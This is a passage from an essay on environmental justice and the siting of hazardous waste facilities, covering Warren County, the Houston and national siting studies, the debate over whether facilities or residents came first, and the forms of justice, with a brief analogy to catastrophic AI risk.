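# Environmental justice, the fair siting of hazardous facilities, and catastrophic AI risk

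## The origins of environmental justice and its first studies

Environmental justice is the claim that people should share environmental burdens, and the power to decide on them, fairly across race and income. The term also refers to the academic field that studies how fairly people share them. Both grew out of local disputes in the United States in the late 1970s and 1980s over where to put garbage and toxic waste, and now also cover air pollution, lead, pesticides and the export of waste to poorer countries. Most accounts of the movement begin in Warren County, a poor rural county in north-eastern North Carolina.

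### Warren County

In the summer of 1978 the Ward Transformer Company of Raleigh, North Carolina, wanted to get rid of oil containing PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), chemicals long used in electrical transformers. Congress had banned their manufacture two years earlier, after laboratory studies linked them to cancer, and lawful disposal was expensive. The company hired a trucker, Robert Burns, who with his sons sprayed the oil along country roads instead. They sprayed 31,000 gallons along some 240 miles of road in 14 counties, according to *From the Archives* (Labalme, 2022). In places the soil held 10,000 parts of PCB per million, 200 times the level at which the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted ground as contaminated. Labalme photographed the later protests as a student at Duke University and first published her account in 1988.

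Ward and Burns went to prison, but the state still had to dispose of about 40,000 cubic yards of soil. It chose to bury the soil in North Carolina, which would cost $2.5 million. Trucking it to an existing landfill in Alabama would have cost $12 million by the state's first estimate and $6.85 million by its second. Incineration looked too expensive, and the EPA had not approved any method of treating the soil where it lay.

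The state then had to choose a site. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, described the steps in *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983). State officials looked at more than 90 locations, found 11 promising, and rejected nine after drilling into the ground. They rated the remaining two, one in Chatham County and the other near the community of Afton in Warren County, essentially equivalent. But the Chatham site belonged to the county, and after residents objected at a public hearing in December 1978, the county commissioners withdrew their offer. The state's attorney general advised that the state had no power to take the land by force. The Warren County site belonged to a couple who were willing to sell.

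People in Warren County learned of the plan from a newspaper five days before Christmas. More than 700 came to a hearing two weeks later, which ran until 2:30 a.m. Their objections were technical as well as political. EPA rules required at least 50 feet between the bottom of such a landfill and the groundwater, and this one would have about seven. According to the Exchange Project's *Real People* (2006), a case history from the University of North Carolina, the state asked the EPA to waive that rule and two others, which required an artificial liner and a system under it to catch leaking fluid. The EPA approved the site in June 1979. The state put the liner and the collection system back into the design only after the county sued.

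In the 1980 census, 60 per cent of Warren County's people were Black, compared with 22 per cent of the state's, and the county ranked 97th of the state's 100 counties in income per head. Shocco Township, which contained the site, had neither a mayor nor a council. State officials denied that race or politics had influenced the choice and said that the site was thinly populated, met the standards and was for sale. The local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People sued in July 1982, but a federal judge, Earl Britt, refused to stop the work, writing that there was "not one shred of evidence" that race had motivated any official.

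The contrast with Chatham County suggests how a site could end up in a Black community without anyone intending to harm its residents. Chatham County owned the land and could refuse, whereas in Warren County a private sale settled the matter before the neighbours knew of it. This does not prove that race played no part, and the residents who sued were convinced that it had. But the documented reasons for the choice were the availability of land and money, and much of the later research has tried to work out how far such reasons are themselves related to race.

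On 15 September 1982, as the first trucks arrived, about 130 people marched two miles from the Coley Springs Baptist Church to the landfill, and police arrested 55 who tried to block the road. The marches continued every day for six weeks, with as many as 500 people on some days, while the state brought in 7,223 truckloads of soil. Police made 523 arrests. Those arrested included Walter Fauntroy, who represented the District of Columbia in Congress, and Joseph Lowery, president of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation that Martin Luther King had led. The state still filled the landfill. According to the Exchange Project, however, the campaign contributed to a voter registration drive, and in 1982 Warren became the first county in North Carolina with a Black majority on its board of commissioners.

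State officials had called the site the "Cadillac of landfills". They did not test it until 1994, when they found traces of dioxins, another group of toxic chemicals, in monitoring wells. Some of those wells lay uphill of the landfill, so the source is uncertain, but in 1997 an independent adviser reported evidence that the landfill was leaking. Governor Jim Hunt, whose administration had chosen the site, put $15 million for a clean-up into the 1998 state budget. Contractors removed and treated the soil between 2002 and the end of 2003, at a cost of $18 million, according to the Exchange Project. Burying the soil there instead of sending it to the Alabama landfill had saved taxpayers about $4.4 million by the state's own estimates, or roughly $11 million in 2003 prices.

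### The basic vocabulary

The landfill near Afton was a locally unwanted land use, or LULU (some writers prefer "undesirable" to "unwanted"). The term covers facilities, such as incinerators and chemical plants, that serve a wide public but burden their neighbours. Such facilities pose a difficulty because most people really are better off for having them, as long as they are somewhere else. Fourteen counties had PCBs on their roadsides, and for four years the people living along those roads had been told not to walk near them or eat food grown nearby. Moving the soil helped all of them but burdened one township. Judge Britt let the work go ahead partly because of the roadside residents' interests, which was a fair reason.

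A hazardous waste facility is a commercial site licensed to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. "Commercial" means that the operator takes in other people's waste for a fee, so a factory that keeps its own waste on its own land does not count. The Warren County landfill does not strictly count either, because the state built it for a single batch of soil, but researchers usually discuss it alongside commercial facilities.

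The host community is the people living near a facility, within the boundary a study or law uses. The boundary can be a township, postal district, county or circle of a given radius, and the choice can change a study's results considerably.

In everyday speech, people often use the words hazard, exposure, risk and harm interchangeably. A hazard is something that can cause damage. Soil full of PCBs is a hazard wherever it lies. Exposure is contact between a person and the hazard, for instance through water, food, air or skin. Risk combines the chance of damage with how bad the damage would be. Harm is damage that has already happened.

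Much of the argument in Warren County was about these differences. Residents objected that the waste would lie just above the groundwater in a county where, according to UNC Libraries, 90 per cent of people relied on wells for drinking water. An EPA scientific adviser replied that nothing would leak out of the landfill, so the distance to the water was irrelevant. The adviser was claiming that exposure would be zero, not that PCBs were harmless. Residents doubted that any landfill stays sealed for good, and William Sanjour, who headed the EPA's hazardous waste implementation branch, publicly agreed with them.

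Exposure was easier to show along the roads. Tests on the breast milk of twelve women found the same form of PCB that Burns had sprayed. Residents also reported more miscarriages and birth defects, and a local doctor reported more congenital illness among her patients. These reports suggest harm but cannot establish it without a comparison with similar people who lived elsewhere. One family sued over a non-medical harm, because the poultry company Perdue had told them that their land was too close to the planned landfill for raising its chickens.

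The first studies in the field measured how close people lived to a hazard, not their exposure, risk or harm. In *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), GAO's staff wrote that researchers, including themselves, had assumed that living near a facility was associated with greater health risk, and they called this an important limitation. They found few data on the health effects of waste sites and almost none on whether those effects fell more heavily on minorities or the poor, and they noted that the EPA's models projected low rates of extra cancer deaths. The early studies can therefore show who lived near unwanted facilities, which matters for property, daily life and fairness in who bears the risk of an accident, but they cannot show who fell ill.

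### Houston

The earliest of the main studies began before the marches in Warren County. In 1979 Robert Bullard, a young sociologist at Texas Southern University, did research for *Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management*, a class-action lawsuit against a landfill planned for Northwood Manor, a middle-class Houston suburb where more than 82 per cent of residents were Black. He and his graduate students marked the city's landfills on a paper map with pushpins. Houston is flat, so hills often turned out to be dumps, and the team investigated any they came across.

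*The Mountains of Houston* (Bullard, 2014) reports that all five landfills and six of the eight incinerators that the city owned between the 1920s and the late 1970s stood in Black neighbourhoods. That was 11 of 13 sites, in a city where 27 per cent of the population was Black at the end of the period. If the sites had been distributed in proportion to population, one would expect three or four in Black neighbourhoods. From 1970 to 1978, the state health department also licensed four private landfills for Houston's waste, all in council districts with mostly minority residents. These sites took household garbage, not hazardous waste.

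The journal article that followed, *Solid Waste Sites and the Black Houston Community* (Bullard, 1983), also attributed the pattern to housing discrimination, the city's lack of zoning, and fifty years of decisions by public officials. The map is much better evidence for the pattern than for any one of these explanations, since each would have put the sites in roughly the same places.

Other writers have quoted a total of 21 of 25 sites in Black neighbourhoods, which comes from adding up every table in the 1983 article. Vicki Been, a law professor at New York University, found in *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994) that this total counts some landfills more than once, because they appear in more than one table. She adds that Bullard's publications do not explain where one neighbourhood stopped and the next began, so nobody else could repeat the count exactly.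 The figure of 11 out of 13 for city-owned sites avoids the double counting, but it still depends on those unexplained boundaries.

### Four landfills in the South-East

After Fauntroy returned from Warren County, he and Representative James Florio asked GAO in December 1982 to determine how the location of hazardous waste landfills related to the race and income of the people living nearby. GAO's staff searched the eight south-eastern states that make up one of the EPA's regions and found four "offsite" landfills, meaning those not attached to an industrial plant. Census Bureau officials mapped each one and supplied 1980 figures for the small census area that contained it and for neighbouring areas with borders within about four miles.

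| Landfill | People in the census area | Black share of area | Black share of state | Area below poverty line | State below poverty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Waste Management, Alabama | 626 | 90% | 26% | 42% | 19% |
| SCA Services, South Carolina | 849 | 38% | 30% | 31% | 16% |
| Industrial Chemical Company, South Carolina | 728 | 52% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Warren County PCB landfill, North Carolina | 804 | 66% | 22% | 32% | 14% |

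Black residents were the majority in three of the four areas, and all four were much poorer than their states. Later writers repeat this finding, but the areas had only about 3,000 people between them, and their racial makeup depends on where the boundaries are drawn. The SCA Services landfill stood in the one area with a white majority, but the three areas closest to it were 92, 74 and 69 per cent Black. Black residents were a minority in three of the four areas neighbouring the Industrial Chemical site, which was itself in a majority-Black area.

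The main alternative to burying the soil in Warren County was to truck it to an existing landfill in Alabama. If the protesters had won the argument for doing that, the soil would probably have gone to the Chemical Waste Management site, the only offsite hazardous waste landfill that GAO found in the state. The site had EPA approval to take PCBs, and the area around it was 90 per cent Black and had a higher poverty rate than Shocco Township.

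GAO acknowledged that its staff had not checked the census figures or established why these sites were chosen. They also did not know the racial mix of each area when its landfill opened, how people were spread around the landfill, or how these communities compared with others in the same state. They had not determined whether any of the landfills put its neighbours at risk. The report's title uses the word "correlation", but four cases are too few to calculate a meaningful one. GAO did have a complete list for one region, and the pattern in it justified a larger study.

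### "Toxic Wastes and Race"

The larger study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), came from the United Church of Christ. Church members in Warren County had asked the denomination for help in 1982, and its Commission for Racial Justice had joined the protests. In 1986 the commission hired Public Data Access, a New York research firm, to study the whole country, and Charles Lee of the commission's staff coordinated the work.

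The report contained two studies. The first covered the 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities that the researchers could identify from an EPA database for the 48 contiguous states, and treated the ZIP code (the American postal district) around each facility as its host community. The researchers grouped ZIP codes by the number and type of facilities in them and compared the average minority share of the population in each group. That share was 12 per cent in ZIP codes with no facility, 24 per cent in those with one, and 38 per cent in those with two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Three of those five landfills, with 40 per cent of the nation's estimated commercial landfill capacity, were in mostly Black or Hispanic communities.

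This stepwise pattern is the study's strongest result, because one would not expect minority share to rise with the number or size of facilities if the two were unrelated. The researchers also tested household income and home values, and they allowed for differences between regions and between urban and rural places. Race remained the best predictor of where the facilities were. They estimated the probability of getting their national findings by chance at less than one in 10,000. However, GAO observed in 1995 that the published report did not include the detailed data behind its ranking of race above income.

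The second study described "uncontrolled" sites, the closed and abandoned dumps on the EPA's list of possible dangers. Its best-known finding is that three out of every five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with at least one such site. By Been's reading of the full report, the disparity was small, at about 57 per cent of Black and Hispanic people compared with 54 per cent of whites, because the sites were so numerous that most Americans lived in a ZIP code with one. This part of the report has better evidence of inequality in where the sites were concentrated. Black residents were heavily over-represented in the metropolitan areas with the most sites, such as Memphis, with 173, and St. Louis, with 160.

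The commission concluded that race had been a factor in the location of commercial facilities. In the body of the report, its researchers wrote more cautiously that the studies "were not designed to show cause and effect". The two statements are consistent if "factor" means only that something connected with race influenced where facilities were located. Many readers took it to mean that companies and officials had deliberately chosen minority neighbourhoods, but data on who lived where in 1980 cannot show that. Nor can the data show whether the facility or the residents came first, which became the main objection of critics, including Been.

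### From local protests to a movement

Communities had fought unwanted facilities long before this. In 1967 Black residents of Houston picketed a city dump where an eight-year-old child had drowned. But the local groups had little contact with one another, and the large environmental organisations had mostly white, better-off members and other priorities. The 1987 report gave the local groups a common set of figures and a name for what they were fighting, "environmental racism", a term the commission's director, Benjamin Chavis, used when the report was released.

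Bullard turned the Houston research and further southern cases into a book, *Dumping in Dixie* (1990), which became a standard text. It argued that unwanted facilities follow the path of least resistance into Black and poor communities. That same year, activists wrote to ten of the largest American environmental and conservation groups and accused them of elitism and paternalism. In 1991 the Commission for Racial Justice brought hundreds of people working on these issues in their own communities to Washington for the first National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. Bullard helped to plan it, according to E Magazine's *Dr. Robert Bullard*. The delegates adopted a set of Principles of Environmental Justice. In a foreword to Bullard, Mohai and colleagues (2007), *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty*, the church's Linda Jaramillo dates the birth of the movement to that meeting. Warren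 County is better known as the movement's birthplace, but the local campaigns began to act together in 1991.

The people of Afton got little from the transformers that had used the PCBs, and nothing from the company that dumped them. Their case raises the question of what follows when a hazard falls on people who gain little from its source. Catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting harm to societies through misuse, accident or loss of human control, raises the same question on a far larger scale.

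## Discriminatory siting or market dynamics

The early studies showed that American hazardous waste facilities in 1980 tended to be in areas with more minority residents than average, but they could not show why. There are two possible explanations. In disparate siting, companies and officials put facilities where poor or minority people already live in disproportionate numbers. In post-siting demographic change, a neighbourhood becomes poorer or more heavily minority after a facility opens. Both can happen in the same place, and neither requires anyone to have intended the disparity.

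### How each process works

A waste company needs a large plot of land, good road or rail access and workers, and it wants to pay as little as possible. People living near cheap land in industrial areas tend to be poor, and because Black and Hispanic Americans are poorer on average, these areas also tend to have minority residents. A company could therefore choose a site on price alone and still end up in a minority neighbourhood.

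In *Which came first, people or pollution?*, a review of the research, Mohai and Saha (2015) discuss a political and a racial explanation alongside this economic one. According to the political explanation, companies expect residents to object, which would cause delays and bad publicity, so they look for places where residents have little money or influence. Activists and scholars call this the "path of least resistance". The racial explanation includes deliberate targeting, but also discrimination that can continue without anyone being prejudiced today. In the early and middle 20th century, zoning officials put industry in or next to minority areas, banks refused loans to minority buyers in white areas, and estate agents steered those buyers elsewhere. A planner who now puts an incinerator on land already zoned for industry is following a neutral rule, but the incinerator still ends up in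 or near a neighbourhood that earlier officials chose for industry.

Demographic change after a facility is sited depends on how often Americans move. Been, who set out this mechanism in a 1994 article, reports that 17 to 20 per cent of households moved each year between 1970 and 1991. A new landfill brings smells, noise and worry about health. Some residents leave, and those with the most money find it easiest. Fewer buyers want their houses, so prices fall and poorer households can afford to move in. Lawyers call moving towards an existing hazard "coming to the nuisance". Race matters separately from income. Where sellers, landlords and banks discriminate, Black families who could pay for a cleaner neighbourhood may not get a home there, so they stay near the landfill or move towards it. Once an area is mostly minority, poorer public services and lax zoning enforcement can make it worse,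 which gives the remaining better-off residents another reason to leave.

This account assumes that a facility lowers the price of nearby homes. In Been's review, most studies of hazardous waste sites found this effect, but slightly more than half of the studies of ordinary landfills and incinerators found none.

Data from a single census cannot distinguish discriminatory siting from later market dynamics. Suppose a facility opened in 1972, and in 1990 the area around it was 60 per cent Black in a city that was 25 per cent Black. If the area was already 60 per cent Black in 1970, the disparity already existed when the site was chosen. If it was 25 per cent Black in 1970, the disparity arose afterwards. A researcher needs each facility's opening date, the census closest to that date and the later censuses, all for the same area. Opening dates are often hard to establish, and the Census Bureau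 redraws its boundaries.

### What counts as disproportionate

Been also questioned what researchers meant by "disproportionate". In a country that is 12 per cent minority, an official might have to choose between a town of 5,000 people, 12 per cent of them minority (600 people), and a town of 1,000 people, 20 per cent of them minority (200 people). Most researchers compared percentages, so they would call choosing the smaller town disproportionate, even though it would expose 400 fewer minority people.

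Head counts and percentages are useful for different purposes, though some have thought that a measure that took account of the number of people affected would be better. The head count shows how much harm a facility could do in total, while the percentage shows whether one group bears more than its share. In the larger town, minority residents would bear 12 per cent of the burden, the same as their share of the country. In the smaller one, they would bear 20 per cent of a much smaller burden. Relying on head counts alone would send nearly every facility to thinly populated places, and North Carolina's officials gave a thin population as one of their reasons for choosing Warren County.

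If every area whose minority percentage is above the national average counts as a minority area, then so does a town that is 13 per cent minority and 87 per cent white. Some of the studies Been reviewed reported only whether areas were above or below the average, but how far above or below also matters.

### Who counts as a neighbour

Most of the early national studies used what Mohai and Saha call the unit-hazard coincidence method, which compares census tracts that contain a facility with all those that do not. The Census Bureau draws tracts to hold roughly 2,500 to 8,000 people. In a companion study, Mohai and Saha explained why the method can hide a disparity. Tracts have similar populations but very different sizes, and those with a hazardous waste facility range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles. In the largest, many of the supposed neighbours live dozens of miles from the site. Facilities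 also tend to be near the edge of their tracts, with about 71 per cent within half a mile of a boundary and 49 per cent within a quarter of a mile.

Suppose a facility is on the north side of a road that divides two tracts. The people across the road live with the same smells and traffic, but the method puts them in the comparison group, along with people a thousand miles away. If they are mostly Black and the northern tract is mostly white, the researcher will record a white host community. The error hardly affects the comparison group, which contains tens of thousands of tracts, but it leaves many of the facility's real neighbours out of the host group. Mohai and Saha had found earlier that tracts close to a host tract resemble it more than they resemble distant ones.

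The alternative is to draw a circle of fixed radius around each facility and count everyone inside it. The census gives figures for tracts, not circles, so researchers have to approximate. In the "50 per cent areal containment" method, they include every tract with at least half its area inside the circle. In "areal apportionment", they count the same fraction of a tract's residents as the fraction of its area inside the circle. If a quarter of a tract with 4,000 residents lies inside, they count 1,000. If the circle covers a fraction *w* of a tract with *p* residents, of whom *m* are minority, the minority share of the host community is the sum of *w* × *m* over all the tracts, divided by the sum of *w* × *p*. The method assumes that people live evenly across each tract, which is a fair approximation in a city but a poor one in a rural tract with a single village.

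Using a circle also requires choosing a radius. Some studies had found that waste sites lowered house prices about six miles away, which is partly why Been preferred tracts to smaller areas. But if a nuisance reaches only a few streets, it will hardly affect most people in a circle with a radius of 3 km, which covers almost 11 square miles.

### The first tests, 1994 to 1997

*Hazardous Waste Facilities*, a 1994 study of metropolitan areas by Anderton, Anderson and colleagues, used census tracts instead of the ZIP codes used in the 1987 church study. The best predictor of a facility was the share of local workers employed in industry. In a companion paper the same year, the team reported no consistent national difference in racial makeup between tracts with and without facilities. These results suggest that companies had an ordinary business reason for their choices. However, industrial employment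 is not entirely separate from race if officials had earlier put industry next to minority neighbourhoods.

Been's article, also from 1994, was an early attempt to follow neighbourhoods over time. It revisited the four south-eastern landfills in the 1983 GAO study and reported the racial makeup of their neighbourhoods at the census closest to each siting decision. The table uses county subdivisions, so its 1980 figures differ from GAO's.

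| Landfill and opening year | Black share, 1970 | Black share, 1980 | Black share, 1990 | State's Black share, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Waste Management, Alabama, 1977 | 84% | 83% | 82% | 25% |
| Industrial Chemical Company, South Carolina, 1972 | 50% | 41% | 32% | 30% |
| SCA Services, South Carolina, 1977 | 69% | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| Warren County PCB landfill, North Carolina, 1979 | not needed | 74% | 74% | 22% |

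When the siting decisions were made, the Black share of the population in each of the four areas was 1.6 to 3.3 times the share in its state. It then fell or stayed about the same, whereas it would have risen if demographic change after siting had caused the disparity.

Been's result for Houston was different. Been removed the sites that Bullard had counted twice and the older city-owned ones, which left seven landfills and three small incinerators. When they opened, five of the ten were in tracts with a higher Black share than the city as a whole. Been took this as a sign of some disparate siting, because only about a quarter of Houston's people were Black. That inference is weak, because the five in ten should be compared with the proportion of all Houston tracts that had a higher Black share than the city, and because ten sites is a small sample.

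The later changes were much clearer. Between 1970 and 1980 the Black share rose around every landfill, and in one tract it more than tripled. By 1990 all seven landfill neighbourhoods had a higher Black share than the city. Most had also become poorer, and all but one of the neighbourhoods whose landfills opened before 1972 had seen house values fall relative to the county. This fits the market explanation, but Been did not compare these areas with similar neighbourhoods that had no landfill, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

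Vicki Been suggested two reasons for the split. First, people move less in the countryside. In the Houston area, 45 per cent of people were in the same home in 1990 as in 1985, compared with 50 to 69 per cent in the four rural counties. Second, the rural landfills were large employers, with 300 staff at the one in Alabama. Incoming workers may have displaced Black residents there, whereas Houston's dumps offered few jobs that anyone would move for.

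Larger studies followed. Michael Oakes, Anderton and Anderson (1996) used three censuses to compare tracts containing hazardous waste facilities with other tracts that had similar levels of industrial employment. According to Mohai and Saha's review, they found no evidence that companies had systematically chosen minority or poor areas, or that facilities had changed the areas around them. Been and Francis Gupta (1997), also using national tract data, found no sign that a high Black share made a tract more likely to receive a facility. Tracts with a high Hispanic share in 1970 were more likely to receive one, and poor tracts were less likely. Been and Francis Gupta also found little change after siting.

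By 1997, national researchers had tested both discriminatory siting and market dynamics and found little support for either. Oakes and colleagues had found no significant difference in Black share between host tracts and other tracts even in 1990, so on their measure there was hardly any racial disparity to explain. The dispute had shifted from what caused the disparity to how to measure it.

### The national study of 2015

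Researchers who drew circles around facilities were getting different results from the national studies, but only for single regions. Manuel Pastor, Jim Sadd and John Hipp (2001) looked at the areas within a quarter of a mile and one mile of hazardous waste facilities in Los Angeles. They found disparate siting, with race a stronger predictor than income, and no sign that minority residents moved towards the facilities afterwards. Since the national studies had all used census tracts, nobody could tell whether the method or the territory accounted for the difference.

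Mohai and Saha tested this by using both methods on the same facilities. They identified 413 hazardous waste facilities operating in 1999 and kept the 319 that had opened between 1966 and 1995, because earlier opening dates were unreliable. They grouped these by five-year period, drew a 3 km circle around each facility, and compared the people inside with everyone outside, using the census closest to the opening date. In all six periods, the host communities had a higher minority share than the rest of the country. When they repeated the analysis with host tracts, the disparities nearly vanished, as they had for Oakes and for Been and Gupta. This is strong evidence that the earlier national studies found little disparity because of their method.

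The disparities also widened after the facilities opened. To see whether the facilities had caused this, Mohai and Saha also checked the censuses before each opening, which few others had done. For facilities that opened from the late 1970s onwards, the white share of the population had usually been falling for a decade or two already, and it kept falling at much the same pace. If a facility had caused the change, one would expect the decline to begin or speed up after it opened. They concluded that companies had put facilities in neighbourhoods that were already changing, perhaps because neighbourhoods where people are moving in and out have fewer local leaders and organisations to resist with.

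They then tested whether race still predicted a facility's location after allowing for property values, education and occupation. The table shows the results for tracts with at least half their area inside a circle.

| Opening years | Facilities | Minority shares that still predicted a facility | Did low property values predict one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 26 | Hispanic | No |
| 1971–75 | 55 | None | No |
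| 1976–80 | 88 | Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander | No |
| 1981–85 | 68 | Black, Hispanic | Yes |
| 1986–90 | 58 | Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander | Yes |
| 1991–95 | 24 | Asian and Pacific Islander | Yes |

Mohai and Saha read these results as strong support for racial explanations, since some minority group's share was significant in almost every period while property values were not significant before 1981. The results are more mixed. The Black share was a significant predictor only for facilities that opened between 1976 and 1985, and for those that opened before 1976 the association was negative after controlling for the other factors. None of the factors distinguished urban from rural areas, although minority Americans and industry are both more likely to be in cities. Urban sites also dominate the result, because a facility in a dense city has many tracts inside its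 circle while a rural one may have none. The study is good evidence of disparate siting but weaker evidence that race, rather than something correlated with it, was the reason.

### Who moves, and who can

A neighbourhood's white share can fall when white residents leave, when minority residents arrive, or when both happen. It can also fall when everyone is leaving but white residents leave faster. Mohai and Saha therefore also examined the number of residents in each racial or ethnic group. Around most groups of facilities, the number of white residents fell and the numbers of Hispanic and Asian residents rose, both before and after the facilities opened, while the number of Black residents changed little. Births and deaths account for some of this. In 2000, births minus deaths added about 15 more people per thousand each year to the Hispanic population than to the white population, which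 over ten years would produce a gap of about 16 per cent even if nobody moved.

Economists have criticised the usual tests for similar reasons. Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2012), in *Meeting Urban Housing Needs*, argued that the evidence on coming to the nuisance was mixed because of the models researchers had used. One way around the problem is to follow individuals. Mohai and Saha report that Jeremy Pais and colleagues (2014) tracked Black and white households in a long-running American survey between 1991 and 2007. White households that moved repeatedly tended to end up in less polluted areas with each move, while Black households that did so tended to end up in more polluted ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and education. This finding supports the idea that moving widens the gap, although the study covered industrial air pollution in general and not the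 opening of particular facilities.

Evidence from individual sites is less clear. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change* followed the areas around seven sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste, from 1970 to 2000. It found many changes but few consistent patterns, and little evidence of any group coming to the nuisance. An earlier working paper by the same researchers put more weight on signs that minority residents and single-parent families with children were moving closer. The researchers suggested that households may see such sites differently, and that opinions can change as a clean-up goes on.

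Whether people choose to live near a facility also depends on which other homes they can get. Peter Christensen, Ignacio Sarmiento-Barbieri and Christopher Timmins (2022), in *Housing Discrimination and the Toxics Exposure Gap in the United States*, answered online rental advertisements in areas with major sources of toxic air pollution, using names that landlords would take for white, Black or Hispanic. For homes with low exposure, enquirers with Black or Hispanic names were 41 per cent less likely to get a reply than those with white names. There was no such gap for homes with high exposure. A Black family might therefore rent a home near a chemical plant because landlords elsewhere did not reply, rather than because it preferred low rent to clean air.

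The experiment does not show how much of the national disparity comes from such refusals. Spencer Banzhaf, Lala Ma and Christopher Timmins (2019) reviewed the economic research on siting by firms, moves by households, bargaining between the two, and discriminatory politics or enforcement. They concluded that economists still did not know how much weight to give each.

### The path of least resistance

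Companies rarely write down why they chose one place over another. The best-known exception is a 1984 report that Cerrell Associates, a Los Angeles consulting firm, wrote for the California Waste Management Board. It covered the politics of siting plants that burn household garbage to generate power. California then had 43 such plants planned or under discussion. The consultants sent questionnaires to the projects' backers and reviewed opinion surveys on nuclear power stations, landfills and similar facilities.

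The consultants concluded that the people least likely to resist were older conservatives who favoured free markets, had no education beyond high school, and lived in small or rural communities. People with a college education, liberals, and the young or middle-aged were the most likely to resist. The consultants wrote that every social group resents having such a plant nearby, but that better-off people have more means to fight it. They therefore advised against building within five miles of middle- and upper-income neighbourhoods.

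The report became public about three years later, through the *Los Angeles Times*. The campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News suggested that companies were applying the report's ideas across the country. Energy Justice Network's *Cerrell Associates' Environmental Discrimination*, which reprints the report with an introduction, calls it the "Master Plan" for siting and says that the three plants California eventually built were all in communities of colour.

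The report supports a narrower claim. It is not about hazardous waste, and race is not among its indicators. It calls low income an unreliable guide to opposition, because poor neighbourhoods in California had often fought these plants too. It most strongly recommends heavy industrial areas with few homes, and it warns cities against sending their garbage to rural communities. It also recommends a citizens' committee free to reject a site or the whole project. Two of the plants that California built, in Long Beach and Commerce, were already making progress when the report appeared, so the consultants' advice cannot explain their locations. The report does show that a public agency paid for advice to weigh residents' political strength alongside geology and roads, and to avoid people with the resources to object.

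The timing of the disparities is better evidence that resistance mattered. Saha and Mohai (2005), in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, examined commercial hazardous waste facilities that opened in Michigan between 1950 and 1990. They found no significant racial or economic disparities at the time of siting before 1970, but clear ones afterwards. Before 1970, few people worried about hazardous waste, local approval was routine and opposition was rare. That changed during the 1970s, especially after the news from Love Canal, a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls where families discovered their homes stood on buried chemical waste. Once affluent white communities began to block facilities, companies had a reason to site them elsewhere.

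If siting were explained entirely by low land prices or by simple prejudice, which was hardly weaker in the 1950s, poorer areas should have received more facilities before 1970 as well. The timing does not prove that local opposition caused the shift, because other things changed in Michigan over those decades, including where people lived. But North Carolina's choice of Warren County, after Chatham County had refused, follows the same pattern.

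### Why the cause matters

Changing how governments choose and approve sites can deal with much of the problem if disparate siting is the main cause, but it will not work for long if the main cause is demographic change after siting. Been pointed out that even if facilities were distributed equally, each would make its neighbourhood less attractive, and poorer and minority households might soon replace those who left. Governments would then need to enforce the laws against housing discrimination, change where they put low-income housing, protect the neighbourhoods that already have facilities, and reduce the waste that makes the facilities necessary. The case for siting reform is stronger after the 2015 findings than it was when Been wrote in 1994, but the housing measures are still needed because discrimination in housing helps to create the segregated areas where companies find little resistance.

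The cause also affects whether the outcome is unfair. Been set out the argument that the market compensates people who move near a landfill through lower housing prices. On this view, they have accepted a worse neighbourhood in return for money they can spend on something else, and removing the landfill might raise their rent. The argument has some force for buyers who knew about the landfill and could have bought elsewhere, but none for people who owned homes there before it opened, because they bear the fall in price. It also doesn't fit Been's own figures for Houston's renters. House values fell around most of the landfills, but rents stayed fairly stable in eight of the ten neighbourhoods, so tenants there got little or no discount for living near a landfill. Been suggested that poor and Black tenants had so few other places to go that demand kept rents up.

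A harder case is a disparity that nobody chose, in which a company bought cheap land, families moved for ordinary reasons, and no official considered race. Some people would call this unfortunate but not unjust, because nobody did wrong, and would rather give poor people money than move landfills. Others, following the philosopher John Rawls, judge social arrangements by how they treat the worst off, whatever anyone intended. The dispute is partly about blame, and it is hard to blame a company for a zoning map that officials drew fifty years earlier. But once a state agency knows that its neutral rules keep sending waste to the same neighbourhoods, it chooses that result, and is responsible for it, each time it approves another site under them.

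## Distributive, procedural and recognition justice

Researchers who study siting mostly ask who lives near which facilities. Warren County's residents cared about that, but they also objected to how the state had made its decision. Sending the soil to Alabama would have removed the hazard from the county without giving people in either place more say over such decisions. Scholars usually distinguish three kinds of complaint, because a remedy for one can leave the others unresolved.

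### What each term means

Distributive justice concerns who bears the burdens of an activity and who receives its benefits. Procedural justice concerns who takes part in a decision, what information they have, and how much power they have over the result. Recognition justice concerns whose standing, culture and knowledge count.

Suppose a county wants to put a landfill beside a fishing village. Distributive justice concerns how much waste the village would take compared with other places. Procedural justice concerns whether the villagers see the plans in time and can vote on them. Recognition justice is at issue if officials accept an engineer's account of how the river floods but dismiss what the villagers know about it.

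Environmental risk can be distributed unfairly by occupation as well as by place. Kuehn (2000), in *A Taxonomy of Environmental Justice*, gives the example of American farmworkers, 90 per cent of whom were people of colour. Activists complained that the EPA often acted quickly to protect people who ate the crops from pesticides, but slowly to protect the people who picked them. Kuehn also stresses that activists want less risk for everyone, not the same risk spread more evenly. A similar dispute arose in California in 2025, when the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) proposed letting local landfills take contaminated soil that now goes to two specialised sites in the Central Valley and to other states. This would have spread the burden, but AP (2025) reported fierce opposition from environmental groups, and a state board voted against weakening the rules.

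Procedures vary in how much power they give the public. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of participation with eight steps, which fall into three groups: non-participation, tokenism and citizen power (Parsons, Fisher and Crease, 2021, *Environmental Justice and Indigenous Environmental Justice*). A hearing at which officials listen and then do as they had planned is near the middle of the ladder.

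### Where the ideas come from

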